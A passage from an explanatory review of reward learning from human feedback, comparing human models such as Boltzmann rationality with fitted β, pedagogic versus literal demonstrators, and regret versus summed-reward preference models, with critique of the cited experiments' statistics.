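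The simulated people gave three kinds of feedback. They demonstrated a route, compared two routes, or looked at a robot's planned route and chose the step at which to stop the robot. In each case they followed the Boltzmann-rational model.

To estimate β, the experimenters gave each simulated person four known rewards to pursue, collected five answers for each, and chose the β that made the 20 answers most probable. The learner then used this β to infer an unknown reward from five more answers. For comparison, a default learner used a β of 1, and a third learner was given the true β. The score was normalized regret, where 0 means doing as well as with the true reward and 1 means doing no better than acting at random.

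The learner with the fitted β did about as well as the one that knew the true β. The default learner did much worse than both when the person was very noisy, because it overestimated β. When the person was more reliable than the default assumed, the default learner's regret was about the same as that of the other two. But underestimating β did raise the squared parameter distance, which Ghosal and colleagues attribute to rewards that differ by a constant but lead to the same behaviour.

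They explain the asymmetry with a short proof. If a person's choice falls short of the best option by some amount, the probability of that choice under the true reward is at most

$$\exp(-\hat\beta \times \text{shortfall})$$

where β̂ is the assumed coefficient. A higher β̂ therefore makes every real mistake stronger evidence against the true reward. They also argue that the learner grows more confident as β̂ rises, so it hedges less.

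Even if the person never errs, the true reward does not always maximize the likelihood. A proposition in the paper says it does, whatever β̂ is, which would make underestimation look safer than it is. Suppose a perfect chooser picks A over B, and A is better by 0.1 under the true reward but by 1 under another candidate. With β̂ = 1, the choice has a probability of 52% under the true reward and 73% under the other, so the wrong reward has the higher likelihood. The case for preferring underestimation therefore depends on the experiments.

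### When the person is biased as well as noisy

In the next experiment, the simulated people had one of three biases from Chan and colleagues' study: myopia, attention to extremes, or optimism (or its reverse, pessimism). They still chose by the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, but applied it to distorted values, so no β describes them exactly.

For demonstrations, fitting β reduced regret when the person was myopic or attended to extremes, but not when they were optimistic or pessimistic. A learner with the correct model of the bias often did much better than one that fitted β. For myopic people, fitting β also helped substantially with comparisons but made little difference with emergency stops.

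Ghosal and colleagues give figures for a person who was both myopic and attentive to extremes, inferred from demonstrations.

| Human model | Regret | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational, β = 1 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| Boltzmann-rational, fitted β | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Correct model of both biases | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The regret of 0.05 remains even with a correct human model, so it comes from sampling error and ambiguity. Using β = 1 adds 0.32, and fitting β removes 0.26 of that without giving the learner any information about the biases. These estimates are noisy. If the runs were independent, the difference between the first two rows is slightly less than two standard errors, and the difference between the last two could easily be zero.

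Much of the benefit may come from assuming a less reliable person, whatever the exact β. On myopic demonstrations, the default learner performed closer to the fitted learner when the experimenters lowered its β to 0.5, and fell further behind when they raised it to 5.

They also used unlimited data to examine why fitting sometimes fails. For extremely optimistic or pessimistic people, the noise model predicted the behaviour badly under every candidate reward. For an extremely myopic person, with a discount rate of 0.1, it predicted the behaviour well under nearly every candidate, so the learner could not distinguish between them. A good fit to behaviour therefore does not guarantee a good inferred reward, as Shah and colleagues had already found with their neural planner.

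A learner can also vary β from one answer to the next. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, a language model estimates the probability D that a person's choice reflects a cognitive bias, and the learner then sets

$$\beta = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-k(\theta - D))}$$

with k and θ tuned on a validation set. This β is always below 1, so the method can only lower the usual default, which is the safer direction. But lowering β equally for all answers would not correct a bias that most people share. Suppose three out of four comparisons favour the worse answer, the ratio in that paper's main simulations. With one β for all of them, the fitted reward favours the worse answer too, however low β is. It favours the better answer only if the unbiased comparisons have a β more than three times that of the biased ones. The method's success therefore depends on how well the language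 model can tell the two apart.

### β also affects which question to ask

A learner that can choose its questions uses β twice, first to pick the question and then to interpret the answer. Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations are the most informative kind of feedback when the person is reliable, but comparisons are more informative when the person is very noisy, even if β is the same for both kinds of feedback. A noisy person giving a demonstration can take any route, and often takes one that reveals little. In a comparison, the learner can offer just two routes that differ in the way it wants to learn about.

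A wrong β can make the learner ask the wrong questions or misread the answers, and which does more harm depends on the errors in β. In one test, the true β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for stops, while the default learner assumed 1 for everything. Most of the harm came from asking the wrong questions. In another test, the learner assumed 10 when the true values were 1, 0.5 and 0.1, and misreading the answers did more harm.

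*Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) reports a more reassuring simulation, in which a learner chose both the question and the person to ask. Adding random amounts of up to 3 to the β values left its performance stable. But the paper describes changing β only in the formula for choosing questions and people, so the result is little evidence about the effect of misreading answers.

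### Seven people on a slippery grid

The user study had seven participants, aged 21 to 58. Each participant pursued five assigned rewards in turn and gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each reward, making 25 demonstrations and 25 comparisons per person. The screen showed the reward for every colour throughout.

The experimenters made the demonstrations difficult on purpose. Participants used the arrow keys to steer a marker that moved six steps per second and kept going in its last direction if they pressed nothing. For comparisons, they had unlimited time and could see both routes and how many steps each had on every colour.

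For each reward, the learner fitted β to a participant's answers for the other four, then inferred that reward. The experimenters compared the fitted β with the default of 1 across the resulting 35 trials.

| Feedback | Result of fitting β | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Lower regret | 0.02 |
| Comparisons | No clear difference | 0.34 |
| Learner chooses between the two | Much lower regret | 0.0001 |

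Participants answered the comparisons almost perfectly, which left little for a better β to improve. The p-values may overstate the evidence for the other two results, because the test counts 35 independent trials even though five trials from one person are likely to resemble each other. The task was also difficult mostly because of the speed and control it required, so the study is good evidence that fitting β helps with clumsy demonstrations, but weaker evidence that it helps with people whose judgement is biased.

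### What do 20 calibration answers buy?

The fitted learner had 25 answers from each person, 20 of them for calibration, while the default learner had five. A fairer comparison would give the default learner 20 more answers about the unknown reward. Ghosal and colleagues never varied the number of answers, so we can't tell from their data whether the 20 answers are better used for calibration or for learning the reward.

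For the five-choice example, the table shows the average log-odds of the true reward, converted to a probability, when the real β is 1 and calibration estimates it exactly.

| Learner | Answers about the unknown reward | Probability of the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated, β = 1 | 5 | 58% |
| Uncalibrated, assumes 0.1 | 25 | 60% |
| Uncalibrated, assumes 1 | 25 | 83% |
| Uncalibrated, assumes 5 | 25 | Practically zero |

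If the default β is much too high, calibration helps far more than extra answers, because the extra answers then make the inference worse. If the default is right or too low, extra answers help more. A developer who follows the advice to err on the low side therefore gains less from calibration. But one calibration can serve many later tasks with the same person, so over ten tasks its 20 answers come to only two per task.

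Calibration is also imprecise. Even with ideally chosen questions, 20 comparisons give a standard error of about a third of β. Ghosal and colleagues report a mean error of only 0.06 for comparisons, but they don't define this error or state which β values it covers. It would be surprisingly small unless β was about 0.2 or lower. If a person makes no mistakes during calibration, the likelihood keeps rising with β, so the formula gives no finite estimate. Someone who is right 95% of the time has more than a one in three chance of giving 20 correct answers in a row. The learner could then overestimate β, which is the more harmful error.

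Ghosal and colleagues mention that β could instead be inferred along with the reward from ordinary answers, which requires no known rewards. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also propose this as future work, but they did vary both β and the amount of data. They simulated demonstrators at four levels of β, from random to optimal, and trained a learner with each assumed β on 1, 7 or 15 demonstrations, over 30 random seeds. They scored each learner by the gap between the probabilities that it and the demonstrator gave to the best action.

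With few demonstrations, the learner did best when β was deliberately set below its true value. Overall, a slight underestimate was better than an overestimate. Like the short horizon in the study by Xu and colleagues, a low β may keep an approximate learner from overfitting when data are scarce. The advantage could also come from the prior or the choice of score.

### Can other feedback make up for a misread kind?

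Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, trained a neural network on four kinds of simulated feedback at once: comparisons, demonstrations, ratings on a five-point scale, and stops. They then made the feedback much noisier than the learner assumed. For comparisons, β was 0.01 in the data and 5 in the learner's model; for demonstrations, it was 0.1 and 10. They also added unmodelled noise to the ratings and misstated how readily the person stops the machine.

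The next table shows the average return over three gridworlds. A return of 100 is near-optimal, and 0 is what random behaviour earns. In the last two columns, the learner received all four kinds of feedback but misread only the kind named in that row.

| Misread feedback | Alone, read correctly | Alone, misread | All four, read correctly | All four, this one misread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 72.5 | 36.6 | 98.4 | 90.7 |
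| Demonstrations | 74.0 | 22.6 | 98.4 | 53.7 |
| Ratings | 53.4 | 31.7 | 98.4 | 100.0 |
| Stops | 73.4 | 31.7 | 98.4 | 96.7 |

The other three kinds of feedback made up for most of the damage from misread comparisons, but not from misread demonstrations. When the learner misread all four kinds, the average return was 49.0, only slightly lower than with misread demonstrations alone. Many single-grid results have standard errors of 10 points or more, so small differences in the table mean little. Baur and colleagues tested whether other feedback makes up for misreading only with all four kinds together, so it remains unclear whether one additional kind would be enough.

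Demonstrations may do more harm because β multiplies a difference in total value between actions, whereas in comparisons it multiplies a difference in average reward per step, which is often small. An apparent mistake in a demonstration can therefore count very heavily at β = 10.

The losses for a single kind of feedback come from noisy data as well as misspecification. At β = 0.01, a person comparing two routes that differ by 1 per step chooses almost at random, like the nearly indifferent chooser in the previous section. A learner could infer little from a few dozen such answers, even with the correct β. Baur and colleagues ran no control with equally noisy data and a correct β, so their results don't show how much of the fall from 72.5 to 36.6 is due to the false human model and how much to the noise.

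The result for demonstrations within the full set is more informative. A learner that knew they were almost random would have largely ignored them and relied on the other three kinds. If those three were enough for a good return, most of the 45-point loss is misspecification error. That is likely but unproven, because no run with only those three was reported.

They report only returns for the tests in which the learner misjudged how noisy the person was, so the effect on EPIC distance is unknown. They measured EPIC distance in a separate comparison, where the learner's assumptions about noise were correct and each combination of feedback had the same budget, 64 answers in the grids. The figures are again averages over the three grids.

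| Feedback | Return | EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 67.8 | 0.56 |
| Demonstrations | 50.4 | 0.64 |
| Ratings | 61.8 | 0.56 |
| Stops | 24.5 | 0.71 |
| Demonstrations and ratings | 80.9 | 0.57 |
| All four | 53.7 | 0.56 |

Two uncorrelated rewards have an EPIC distance of 0.71, so the learner recovered almost nothing of the true reward from stops alone. Comparisons beat demonstrations on both measures in every grid, although the simulated demonstrators were very reliable. Using equal numbers of each may not be a fair test, however. Baur and colleagues capped demonstrations at about 16 in the grids because more would add little, and a demonstration contains many choices while a comparison contains one. In Lunar Lander, with a budget of 256, demonstrations scored 115.7 and comparisons 47.5.

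At an equal budget, all four kinds of answers together earned less than comparisons alone. The larger number of answers therefore probably explains much of the full set's return of 98.4 in the misreading tests. Those tests seem to have used the paper's standard allocation for grids, which is 64 comparisons, one demonstration, 64 ratings and 256 stops. An appendix indicates that they reused the equal-budget models instead, but the returns don't match. If they did use the standard allocation, a single misread demonstration lowered the learner's return by about 45 points, even though the learner read the other 384 answers correctly.

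## People who demonstrate in order to teach

The people in the experiments described so far strayed from the best route because they were biased, clumsy or had too few options. Someone who knows a robot is learning from them may also stray on purpose, to make their wishes clear. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) examines what happens when the robot is wrong about whether the person is teaching.

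In one example, a robot knows that it may walk on the pavement and has to find out whether the grass is allowed too. A literal person just does the task, so if the grass is allowed, they are equally likely to walk on either surface. A pedagogic person chooses actions that show what they want, so if the grass is allowed, they always walk on it. The literal robot assumes the person is literal, and the pedagogic robot assumes they are pedagogic.

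Suppose each robot starts with even odds that the grass is allowed, then sees the person take the pavement. The literal robot lowers that probability to 1/3. The pedagogic robot lowers it to zero, because a teacher would have used the grass if it were allowed. The pedagogic robot's inference is too strong if the person was literal, and the literal robot's is too weak if the person was teaching. The table gives the log loss after one walk, averaged over the two possible rewards.

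| Person | Robot | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pedagogic | 0 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 0.20 |
| Literal | Literal | 0.48 |
| Literal | Pedagogic | Infinite |

The last figure is infinite because a literal person takes the pavement half the time even when the grass is allowed, and when that happens the pedagogic robot gives the true reward zero probability.

### The order holds in every task

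Milli and Dragan prove that the four pairings come in this order, apart from ties, whatever the task. They treat it as a game in which the person and the robot share one payoff U, which can be the accuracy of the inference or the reward that the robot goes on to earn. Write H₀ for the literal person and R₀ for the robot that does best with them. H₁ is a person who does at least as well with R₀ as the literal person does, and R₁ is the robot that does best with H₁. Then

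$$U(R_1,H_1) \ge U(R_0,H_1) \ge U(R_0,H_0) \ge U(R_1,H_0)$$

The first and last inequalities hold because each robot is the best one for its own kind of person. The middle one holds because the literal robot never does worse with a person who teaches than with one who doesn't. The proof therefore allows for clumsy teachers, but it requires each robot to have an exactly correct model of one kind of person.

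Milli and Dragan conclude that misreading a literal person is worse than misreading a teacher. It does lead to a lower final payoff, but their ranking of the payoffs doesn't determine which mistake reduces the payoff more. For example, the ranking allows payoffs of 100 for a teacher read correctly, 60 for a teacher misread, 55 for a literal person read correctly and 50 for a literal person misread. Misreading a teacher then lowers the payoff by 40 and misreading a literal person lowers it by only 5, so if both kinds of people were equally common, the pedagogic robot would average 75 and the literal robot 57.5. The ranking does guarantee that the literal robot has the better worst case (55 against 50 here), which matters to a cautious designer who doesn't know which kind of person to expect.

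### Fifty-eight people and eight rewards

The human data came from an experiment that Ho, Littman and colleagues published in 2016 in *Showing versus Doing*. They recruited 60 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and excluded two because of missing data. Participants moved across a grid to a goal worth 10 points. The grid had orange, purple and cyan tiles, and each colour was either safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2 points), so there were eight possible rewards. The experimenters assigned these rewards by telling participants which colours were safe and paying them two cents per point.

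Half of the participants only had to do the task. The experimenters told the other half that another person would watch their path and then use what they had learned on a different grid, and that they would receive that person's points as a bonus. Each participant gave one demonstration for each reward, for a total of 464.

The teachers stepped on a wider variety of safe colours and often looped back over them, returning to a square 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for the others. They still earned about as many points. A standard learner that took every path literally also inferred the rewards better from the teachers' paths than from the others'.

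### A model of the teacher

The literal human model is the Boltzmann-rational one. For the pedagogic model, Milli and Dragan used the work of Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*. It assumes that the teacher also chooses by the Boltzmann formula, but with a bonus added to the reward for each step:

$$r'_t = r_t + \kappa\,\big[b_{t+1} - b_t\big]$$

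b is the probability that the literal robot currently assigns to the true reward, and κ sets how much the teacher cares about raising b. With eight possible rewards, b starts at 1/8. If the teacher doesn't discount the future, the bonuses over a path add up to κ times the total rise in b. This explains the loops, because another pass over safe tiles loses no points and can make the robot more confident that they are safe.

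Ho and colleagues chose the model's settings so that its simulated paths looked like human ones, which is looser than a statistical fit. They also fitted the model to each participant in a further test. Allowing for a wish to teach significantly improved the fit for seven of the eight rewards among the teachers, but for only one reward among the other participants.

### The robot that expected teaching gained nothing from it

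Milli and Dragan gave both robots the demonstrations from both groups and counted how often each robot's most probable reward was the true one. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. They plotted the accuracies without printing the values, but they reported how they ranked.

| Person | Robot | Rank in theory | Rank with real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | Pedagogic | 1 | 2 |
| Teaching | Literal | 2 | 1 |
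| Doing the task | Literal | 3 | 3 |
| Doing the task | Pedagogic | 4 | 4 |

As the theory predicts, the literal robot did significantly better with teachers than the pedagogic robot did with people who were just doing the task. Surprisingly, the pedagogic robot was less accurate than the literal one even with people who were trying to teach (first two rows), although the pedagogic model predicted those people's actions better than the literal model did.

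The difference in the first two rows is not statistically significant, so the pedagogic robot may be no worse with teachers. But it should have done better, as it did when Milli and Dragan replaced the real teachers with simulated ones that followed the pedagogic model. The real teachers must have departed from the model in ways that hurt the pedagogic robot more. In her doctoral thesis, *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, Milli (2022) still maintains that assuming approximately rational behaviour gives robust inferences when the person is teaching.

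### Do some teachers not teach?

Milli and Dragan hypothesize that some of the people asked to teach were literal some or all of the time. In the ranking, the literal robot's two results lie between the pedagogic robot's best and worst, which suggests why literal behavior would hurt the pedagogic robot more.

The literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the people doing the task, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of the teachers. In a mixture of the two models, the person follows the pedagogic model at each step with probability α and the literal model otherwise. The single value of α that best fit all the teachers was 0.5, but the best values for individuals tended to cluster in two groups, which suggests that people differ greatly in how much they teach.

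They simulated teachers of each kind to see how much this matters. The paper does not give the first figure in the table, but that figure follows from their statement that accuracy dropped by ten points.

| Simulated teachers | Accuracy of the pedagogic robot |
|---|---|
| All follow the pedagogic model | About 100% |
| All mix the two models equally, step by step | 97% |
| 70% follow the pedagogic model, 30% the literal one | 90% |
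| Each has the α estimated for one real teacher | 90% |

The literal robot's accuracy hardly changed. Variation between people harmed the pedagogic robot's accuracy more than half-hearted teaching by everyone did. This is probably because someone who teaches at half of their steps still gives some signals on most paths, while someone who never teaches gives none, and the robot treats missing signals as evidence of danger. The 90% in the third row implies that the robot was right about only two thirds of the literal people. The robot errs because it applies one human model to people who differ, a problem that also arises when annotators of text disagree.

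The hypothesis explains only part of the result. Milli and Dragan note that even after losing ten points, the pedagogic robot would still beat the literal one in simulation. With real teachers it lost its whole advantage, so the teachers must also have departed from the model in ways that nobody has identified.

The improved fit is also weaker evidence for the hypothesis than it looks. Milli and Dragan found that an α of 0.01 or 0.99 fits far better than 0 or 1. Suppose the literal model gives some step a probability of one in a million and the pedagogic model gives it 50%. Mixing in 1% of the pedagogic model raises the probability to 0.5%, which adds 8.5 to the log-likelihood of that step and subtracts at most 0.01 from that of any other. A mixture can therefore fit much better because it raises the probability of a few surprising steps, even if people don't switch between doing and teaching.

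Another possible explanation is that the robots assumed different amounts of noise. Ho and colleagues set β to 1 for the teacher and to 1/3 for the person the literal observer expects. Milli and Dragan adopted these settings without listing the values. If their literal robot used 1/3, it also expected a noisier person, which Ghosal and colleagues found to be the safer mistake. Some of its robustness might come from the low β.

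Human observers did slightly better when they expected teaching. Ho and colleagues showed the 464 demonstrations to new participants and told some of them that the demonstrator was trying to show which colours were safe. This multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.14, enough to raise someone's accuracy from 80% to 82%. The effect was barely significant, but they found no sign that it depended on whether the demonstrator had really been teaching. People may therefore interpret teaching in a way that does less harm when they are wrong to expect it.

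The teachers also thought they were teaching a person, while the pedagogic model assumes they believed they were teaching a literal Bayesian robot. Ho, Cushman and colleagues later argued that communicative demonstration depends on a shared understanding between teacher and learner, which lets each pause or repetition have a special meaning. A teacher who relied on that understanding might behave quite differently from what the model predicts.

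### Predicting behaviour and inferring the reward

Milli and Dragan tried to fix the pedagogic robot by giving it the mixture as its human model. The mixture predicted the teachers' actions far better than either original model, but the robot's inferences did not improve.

They explain this by distinguishing two measures of a human model m. The predictive likelihood is the probability that the model gives to the observed behaviour x when the reward θ is known. The inferential likelihood is the probability that the robot gives to the true reward after seeing the behaviour:

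$$\text{predictive: } m(x \mid \theta) \qquad\quad \text{inferential: } \frac{p(\theta)\,m(x \mid \theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} p(\theta')\,m(x \mid \theta')}$$

Here p is the prior probability of a reward, and the sum runs over all candidate rewards θ′. With several observations, each measure is the product of its values for the individual observations. The measures differ because of the denominator on the right, which means that a model gets no inferential credit for predicting behaviour that is equally likely under every reward.

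They prove that the two measures can disagree with an example of two rewards and three possible demonstrations. Nine observations contain the first reward three times and the second six times. One model has four times the predictive likelihood of the other, but its inferential likelihood is lower, at 0.125 against 0.148. (The paper prints the second value with an extra factor of 2/3, which would reverse the comparison.)

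The example has a weakness, however. The model that predicts better matches the observed frequencies exactly, and it does worse at inference only because the robot assumes that the two rewards are equally common when one is twice as common. With that assumption corrected, the same model does better on both measures (0.148 versus 0.128 on the inferential one).

Another invented example shows that their conclusion doesn't depend on this flaw. Orange tiles are equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and the robot starts with those odds. People keep to the left 95% of the time out of habit, whether orange is safe or dangerous. They step on an orange tile 60% of the time if orange is safe and 40% of the time if it is dangerous.

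| Human model | Typical probability given to the behaviour | Reward inferred correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the habit, has the orange tiles the wrong way round | 39% | 40% |
| Ignores the habit, right about the orange tiles | 26% | 60% |

The first model predicts much better because it captures a habit that gives no information about the reward. Many steps in a grid take the person towards the goal, so a model can get most of its predictive score from steps that barely help distinguish one reward from another. This is consistent with the bound linking closer models to better inferred rewards, because the bound only limits how large the error can be, and the closer of two models can still produce the larger error.

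A good fit to behaviour can't show that a human model is good enough for inferring rewards, as with Shah and colleagues' neural planner. Testing that requires people whose rewards are known, as they were here. Milli and Dragan suggest choosing the model that maximizes the inferential likelihood directly, but note that the denominator makes this much harder to compute. Schwarzer and colleagues' direct method avoids the problem by not modelling behaviour.

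### Would more demonstrations help?

Milli and Dragan's experiment doesn't show whether the gaps shrink as demonstrations are added, because each participant gave only one per reward. The proof doesn't show this either, only that the ranking holds for any number of demonstrations, since a "demonstration" in the proof could be a hundred walks.

The grass example suggests that they shrink for only one of the two mistakes. Suppose a literal person uses allowed grass on half of their walks, a teacher uses it on 95%, and both stray onto forbidden grass on 5%. The table shows how often each robot guesses correctly when the grass is allowed and the person is literal.

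| Walks | Literal robot | Pedagogic robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 81% | 50% |
| 15 | 98% | 50% |

Each time the person walks on the grass, the pedagogic robot multiplies by 19 the odds that grass is allowed, and each time they walk on the pavement, it divides those odds by 19. After any odd number of walks, its guess is right only half the time, yet it is at least 95% sure. If the person used the grass on only 40% of walks, the pedagogic robot would settle on the wrong answer, while the literal robot would still settle on the right one.

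A literal robot that watches a teacher learns more slowly than a pedagogic robot would, but both eventually infer the correct reward. In this example, mistaking a teacher for a literal person has much the same effect as having less data, while the opposite mistake causes misspecification error.

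## What people judge when they compare two stretches of behaviour

The simulated people in the earlier experiments compared two routes by the reward collected on each, and reward-learning methods usually model real people the same way. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people instead judge how good the decisions were. They tested both human models on simulated and real comparisons with varying amounts of data, so their results bear directly on whether a better human model helps more than extra data.

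### Summed reward and the regret model

People in these studies compare segments, which are short stretches of behaviour such as three moves on a grid. The summed-reward model applies the Bradley-Terry model to each segment's total reward. It uses only these totals, not where a segment begins or ends. If every move costs 1, two moves towards a goal and two moves away from it both total −2, so the model gives each an equal chance of being preferred.

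The regret model measures how far a segment falls short of the best available decisions. When moves have certain results, the shortfall is

$$\text{shortfall} = V^*(\text{start}) - \big[\text{reward in the segment} + V^*(\text{end})\big]$$

where V\*(s) is the most reward that anyone could still collect from state s. The log-odds of choosing one segment over another equal the second segment's shortfall minus the first's. Knox and colleagues call the shortfall "regret", but it belongs to the behaviour that someone is judging, unlike the learner's regret in the earlier sections. When moves have uncertain results, the model scores each decision by its expected result, so buying an overpriced lottery ticket is equally bad whether or not the ticket wins.

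Suppose a delivery van is five moves from its destination on a single road. Arriving gives a reward of 50, and every other move gives −1, except the move onto a brick square just ahead, which gives −2. The highest possible total from here is 45. In one segment, the van drives three moves towards the destination and crosses the brick. In the other, it drives three moves the wrong way on plain road.

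| | Towards the destination | Away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward in the segment | −4 | −3 |
| Most reward still to be had afterwards | 49 | 42 |
| Shortfall from 45 | 0 | 6 |
| Chance of being chosen, summed-reward model | 27% | 73% |
| Chance of being chosen, regret model | 99.8% | 0.2% |

Most people would presumably pick the first segment. A learner that assumes people compare summed reward will treat this choice as evidence for the false conclusion that brick carries a smaller penalty than plain road.

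The error takes another form if the learner can give any number to any move. The person's choices then fit a "reward" of 0 for each move towards the destination and −2 for each move away, since the wrong turn loses 6 over three moves. These numbers are the moves' advantages (how much each one loses compared with the best move). *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when a learner treats advantages as rewards. The van could still use these numbers to drive well on this road, but they would be wrong if the destination moved to the other end.

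The regret model also makes the demanding assumption that people can tell good decisions from bad ones. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this will be less true where people have little expertise.

### Fifty people and a delivery van

The experiment tested the two models in a town laid out as a 10-by-10 grid, with the same payments as in the example. Hitting a sheep ended the trip and cost 50, a coin paid 1 and a roadblock cost 1. Bad moves were easy to spot, but the best move was often hard to find, so the task did not favour the regret model's assumption. Participants learned the assigned reward as the van's profit in dollars, practised driving, and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments, most of them three moves long.

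Knox and colleagues recruited 143 people, then excluded 58 for doing poorly on a comprehension test and another 35 for preferring at least once to hit a sheep. The remaining 50 people gave 1,812 usable preferences, so the results describe people who understood the task and paid attention.

The next table shows how well each model predicted these preferences when given the true reward. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave each answer. The last column converts the loss back to a typical probability.

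| Human model | Loss | Typical probability given to an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.693 | 50% |
| Summed reward | 0.620 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56% |
| Free weights on start value, reward and end value | 0.548 | 58% |

The regret model predicts better, but neither predicts individual answers well. Knox and colleagues chose many pairs because the two models disagree on them, so the regret model's advantage might be smaller for random pairs.

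The last row shows that the regret model is also wrong. It gives the start value, the reward and the end value weights of −1, 1 and 1, but the weights that best fit people's answers were −0.53, 1 and 0.94. People therefore gave the end value almost as much weight as the regret model does, but gave the start value only about half as much. The summed-reward model gives both values zero weight.

### How many answers make up for the weaker model?

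In the simulated study, Knox and colleagues generated 100 delivery grids with different layouts and rewards. They used each human model to label random pairs of three-move segments, then inferred the reward from those labels with a learner that used the same model. They planned the best behaviour under the inferred reward and scored it on a scale where 0 is random driving and 1 is the best possible. They counted a score above 0.9 as near-optimal.

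The second and third columns below add up their counts of successful grids. The last column is an estimate, interpolated between the tested sizes, of how many summed-reward answers would match the regret learner's result in that row.

| Answers | Regret: near-optimal grids | Summed reward: near-optimal grids | Summed-reward answers needed to match regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51 | 41 | About 9 |
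| 10 | 66 | 52 | About 21 |
| 30 | 83 | 73 | About 170 |
| 100 | 90 | 80 | 1,000 |
| 300 | 97 | 86 | More than 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 95 | 90 | More than 3,000 |
| 3,000 | 96 | 91 | More than 3,000 |

The regret learner did as well with 100 answers as the summed-reward learner did with 1,000. This tenfold difference is rough because each count near 90 has a standard error of about 3. The summed-reward learner could need anywhere from a few hundred answers to several thousand to match the regret learner's result.

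However, each learner received answers that followed its own model exactly, so neither had any misspecification error, and the comparison does not test a true human model against a false one. The gap arises because answers based on regret reveal more about the reward, much as some of the biased demonstrators in Chan and colleagues' study revealed more than rational ones. The regret learner was also at a disadvantage, because it needs the value of every state under each reward it considers, and it approximated those values from policies computed beforehand.

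The advantage also depends on segment length. With noise-free labels and segments of 20 moves, the two learners did about equally well. Longer segments are more likely to reach the end of the task, and the two models coincide when both segments start in the same place and run to the end.

Knox and colleagues also gave each learner the other model's labels, which introduces misspecification error. Each learner did worse than the one whose model had generated the labels. Assuming summed reward when the labels followed regret did less harm than assuming regret when they followed summed reward, so the regret model may be less robust when it is false. They plotted these results but did not give the percentages.

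The human answers are the more relevant test because both learners used the same ones. Knox and colleagues split the 1,812 preferences into equal sets and inferred a reward from each.

| Answers per set | Number of sets | Result | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,812 | 1 | Both near-optimal, regret slightly better | – |
| 906 | 2 | Both near-optimal, regret slightly better | – |
| 362 | 5 | Both always near-optimal, regret slightly better | 0.043 |
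| 181 | 10 | Both always near-optimal, regret better in 7 sets | 0.028 |
| 91 | 20 | Regret near-optimal more often | 0.007 |
| 36 | 50 | Regret near-optimal more often | 0.003 |
| 18 | 100 | Regret near-optimal more often | 0.076 |

The summed-reward learner failed on some of the ten sets with 91 answers but succeeded on all of them with 181, so on this task 181 answers were enough to make up for its worse human model. Even if the regret learner had succeeded every time with 18 answers, the smallest number tested, its better model would have cut the number of answers needed by at most a factor of ten.

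This measure is lenient. The learner had to infer only six numbers, such as the penalty for brick and the reward for a coin, and could still drive well in this town with some of them wrong. Knox and colleagues therefore tried the inferred rewards in 100 other towns with the same true reward. The two models did about equally well at four of the seven set sizes, but with 91 and with 362 answers the summed-reward learner failed roughly twice as often. Apparently the misspecified model still caused some error that didn't show in the original town. The evidence is thin, because the comparison at 362 answers uses only five inferred rewards per model.

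### The kind of comparison can matter more than the number

Those results depend on a second round of comparisons, which Knox and colleagues collected specifically to help the summed-reward learner. After the first round of 1,437 answers, the regret learner had scored 0.999 and the summed-reward learner −12.7, far worse than driving at random.

In the first round, both segments in a pair always contained the same number of moves before the trip ended. Adding 2 to the reward for every move therefore raises both totals by the same amount and leaves the predicted choices unchanged. But a move with a reward of −1 now has a reward of 1, so the best plan is to keep driving and never arrive. No number of such pairs can be used to distinguish these two rewards. Adding a constant does affect the regret model's predictions, because it changes which moves are best.

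The second round included pairs in which one segment ended earlier than the other. The learner treats the reward after a trip ends as zero, so it can infer from these pairs whether an extra move raises or lowers the total reward. When Knox and colleagues removed only these pairs from the full dataset, the score fell back to −12.7. The summed-reward learner did far better with 181 answers that included some of these pairs than with 1,437 that included none.

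Gambles cause a similar problem. In one of their examples, a safe action gives no reward, while a risky one loses 10 half the time and wins some amount the other half. The risk is worth taking if the win is 11 but not if it is 9. Someone who judges by summed reward and never errs gives the same answers in both cases, preferring the win to the safe result and the safe result to the loss. As with the noisy chooser in Chan and colleagues' proof, Boltzmann errors could in principle reveal the size of the win, but with β = 1 a learner would need tens of thousands of answers to tell 11 from 9.

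Knox and colleagues confirmed this in simulation with 3,000 comparisons per grid. When entering a risky square gave a reward of 1,000 or −50 with equal probability, the regret learner reached near-optimal behaviour in all ten grids, while the summed-reward learner did so in none. Each learner again had a correct human model.

### Changing people to fit the model

A developer can also reduce misspecification error by changing how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried three ways of doing this in the delivery task, without altering the assigned reward. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a machine on a reward inferred from human judgements.)

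The first intervention displayed each segment's summed reward or regret next to it, without telling people to use the figure. This requires knowing the true reward, so it only tests whether people can be influenced. The second taught people to calculate one of the two quantities and had them practise choosing by it, then collected their answers in either the same task or a new one with a different reward. The third changed only the wording of the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", while the others saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" (for summed reward) or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" (for regret).

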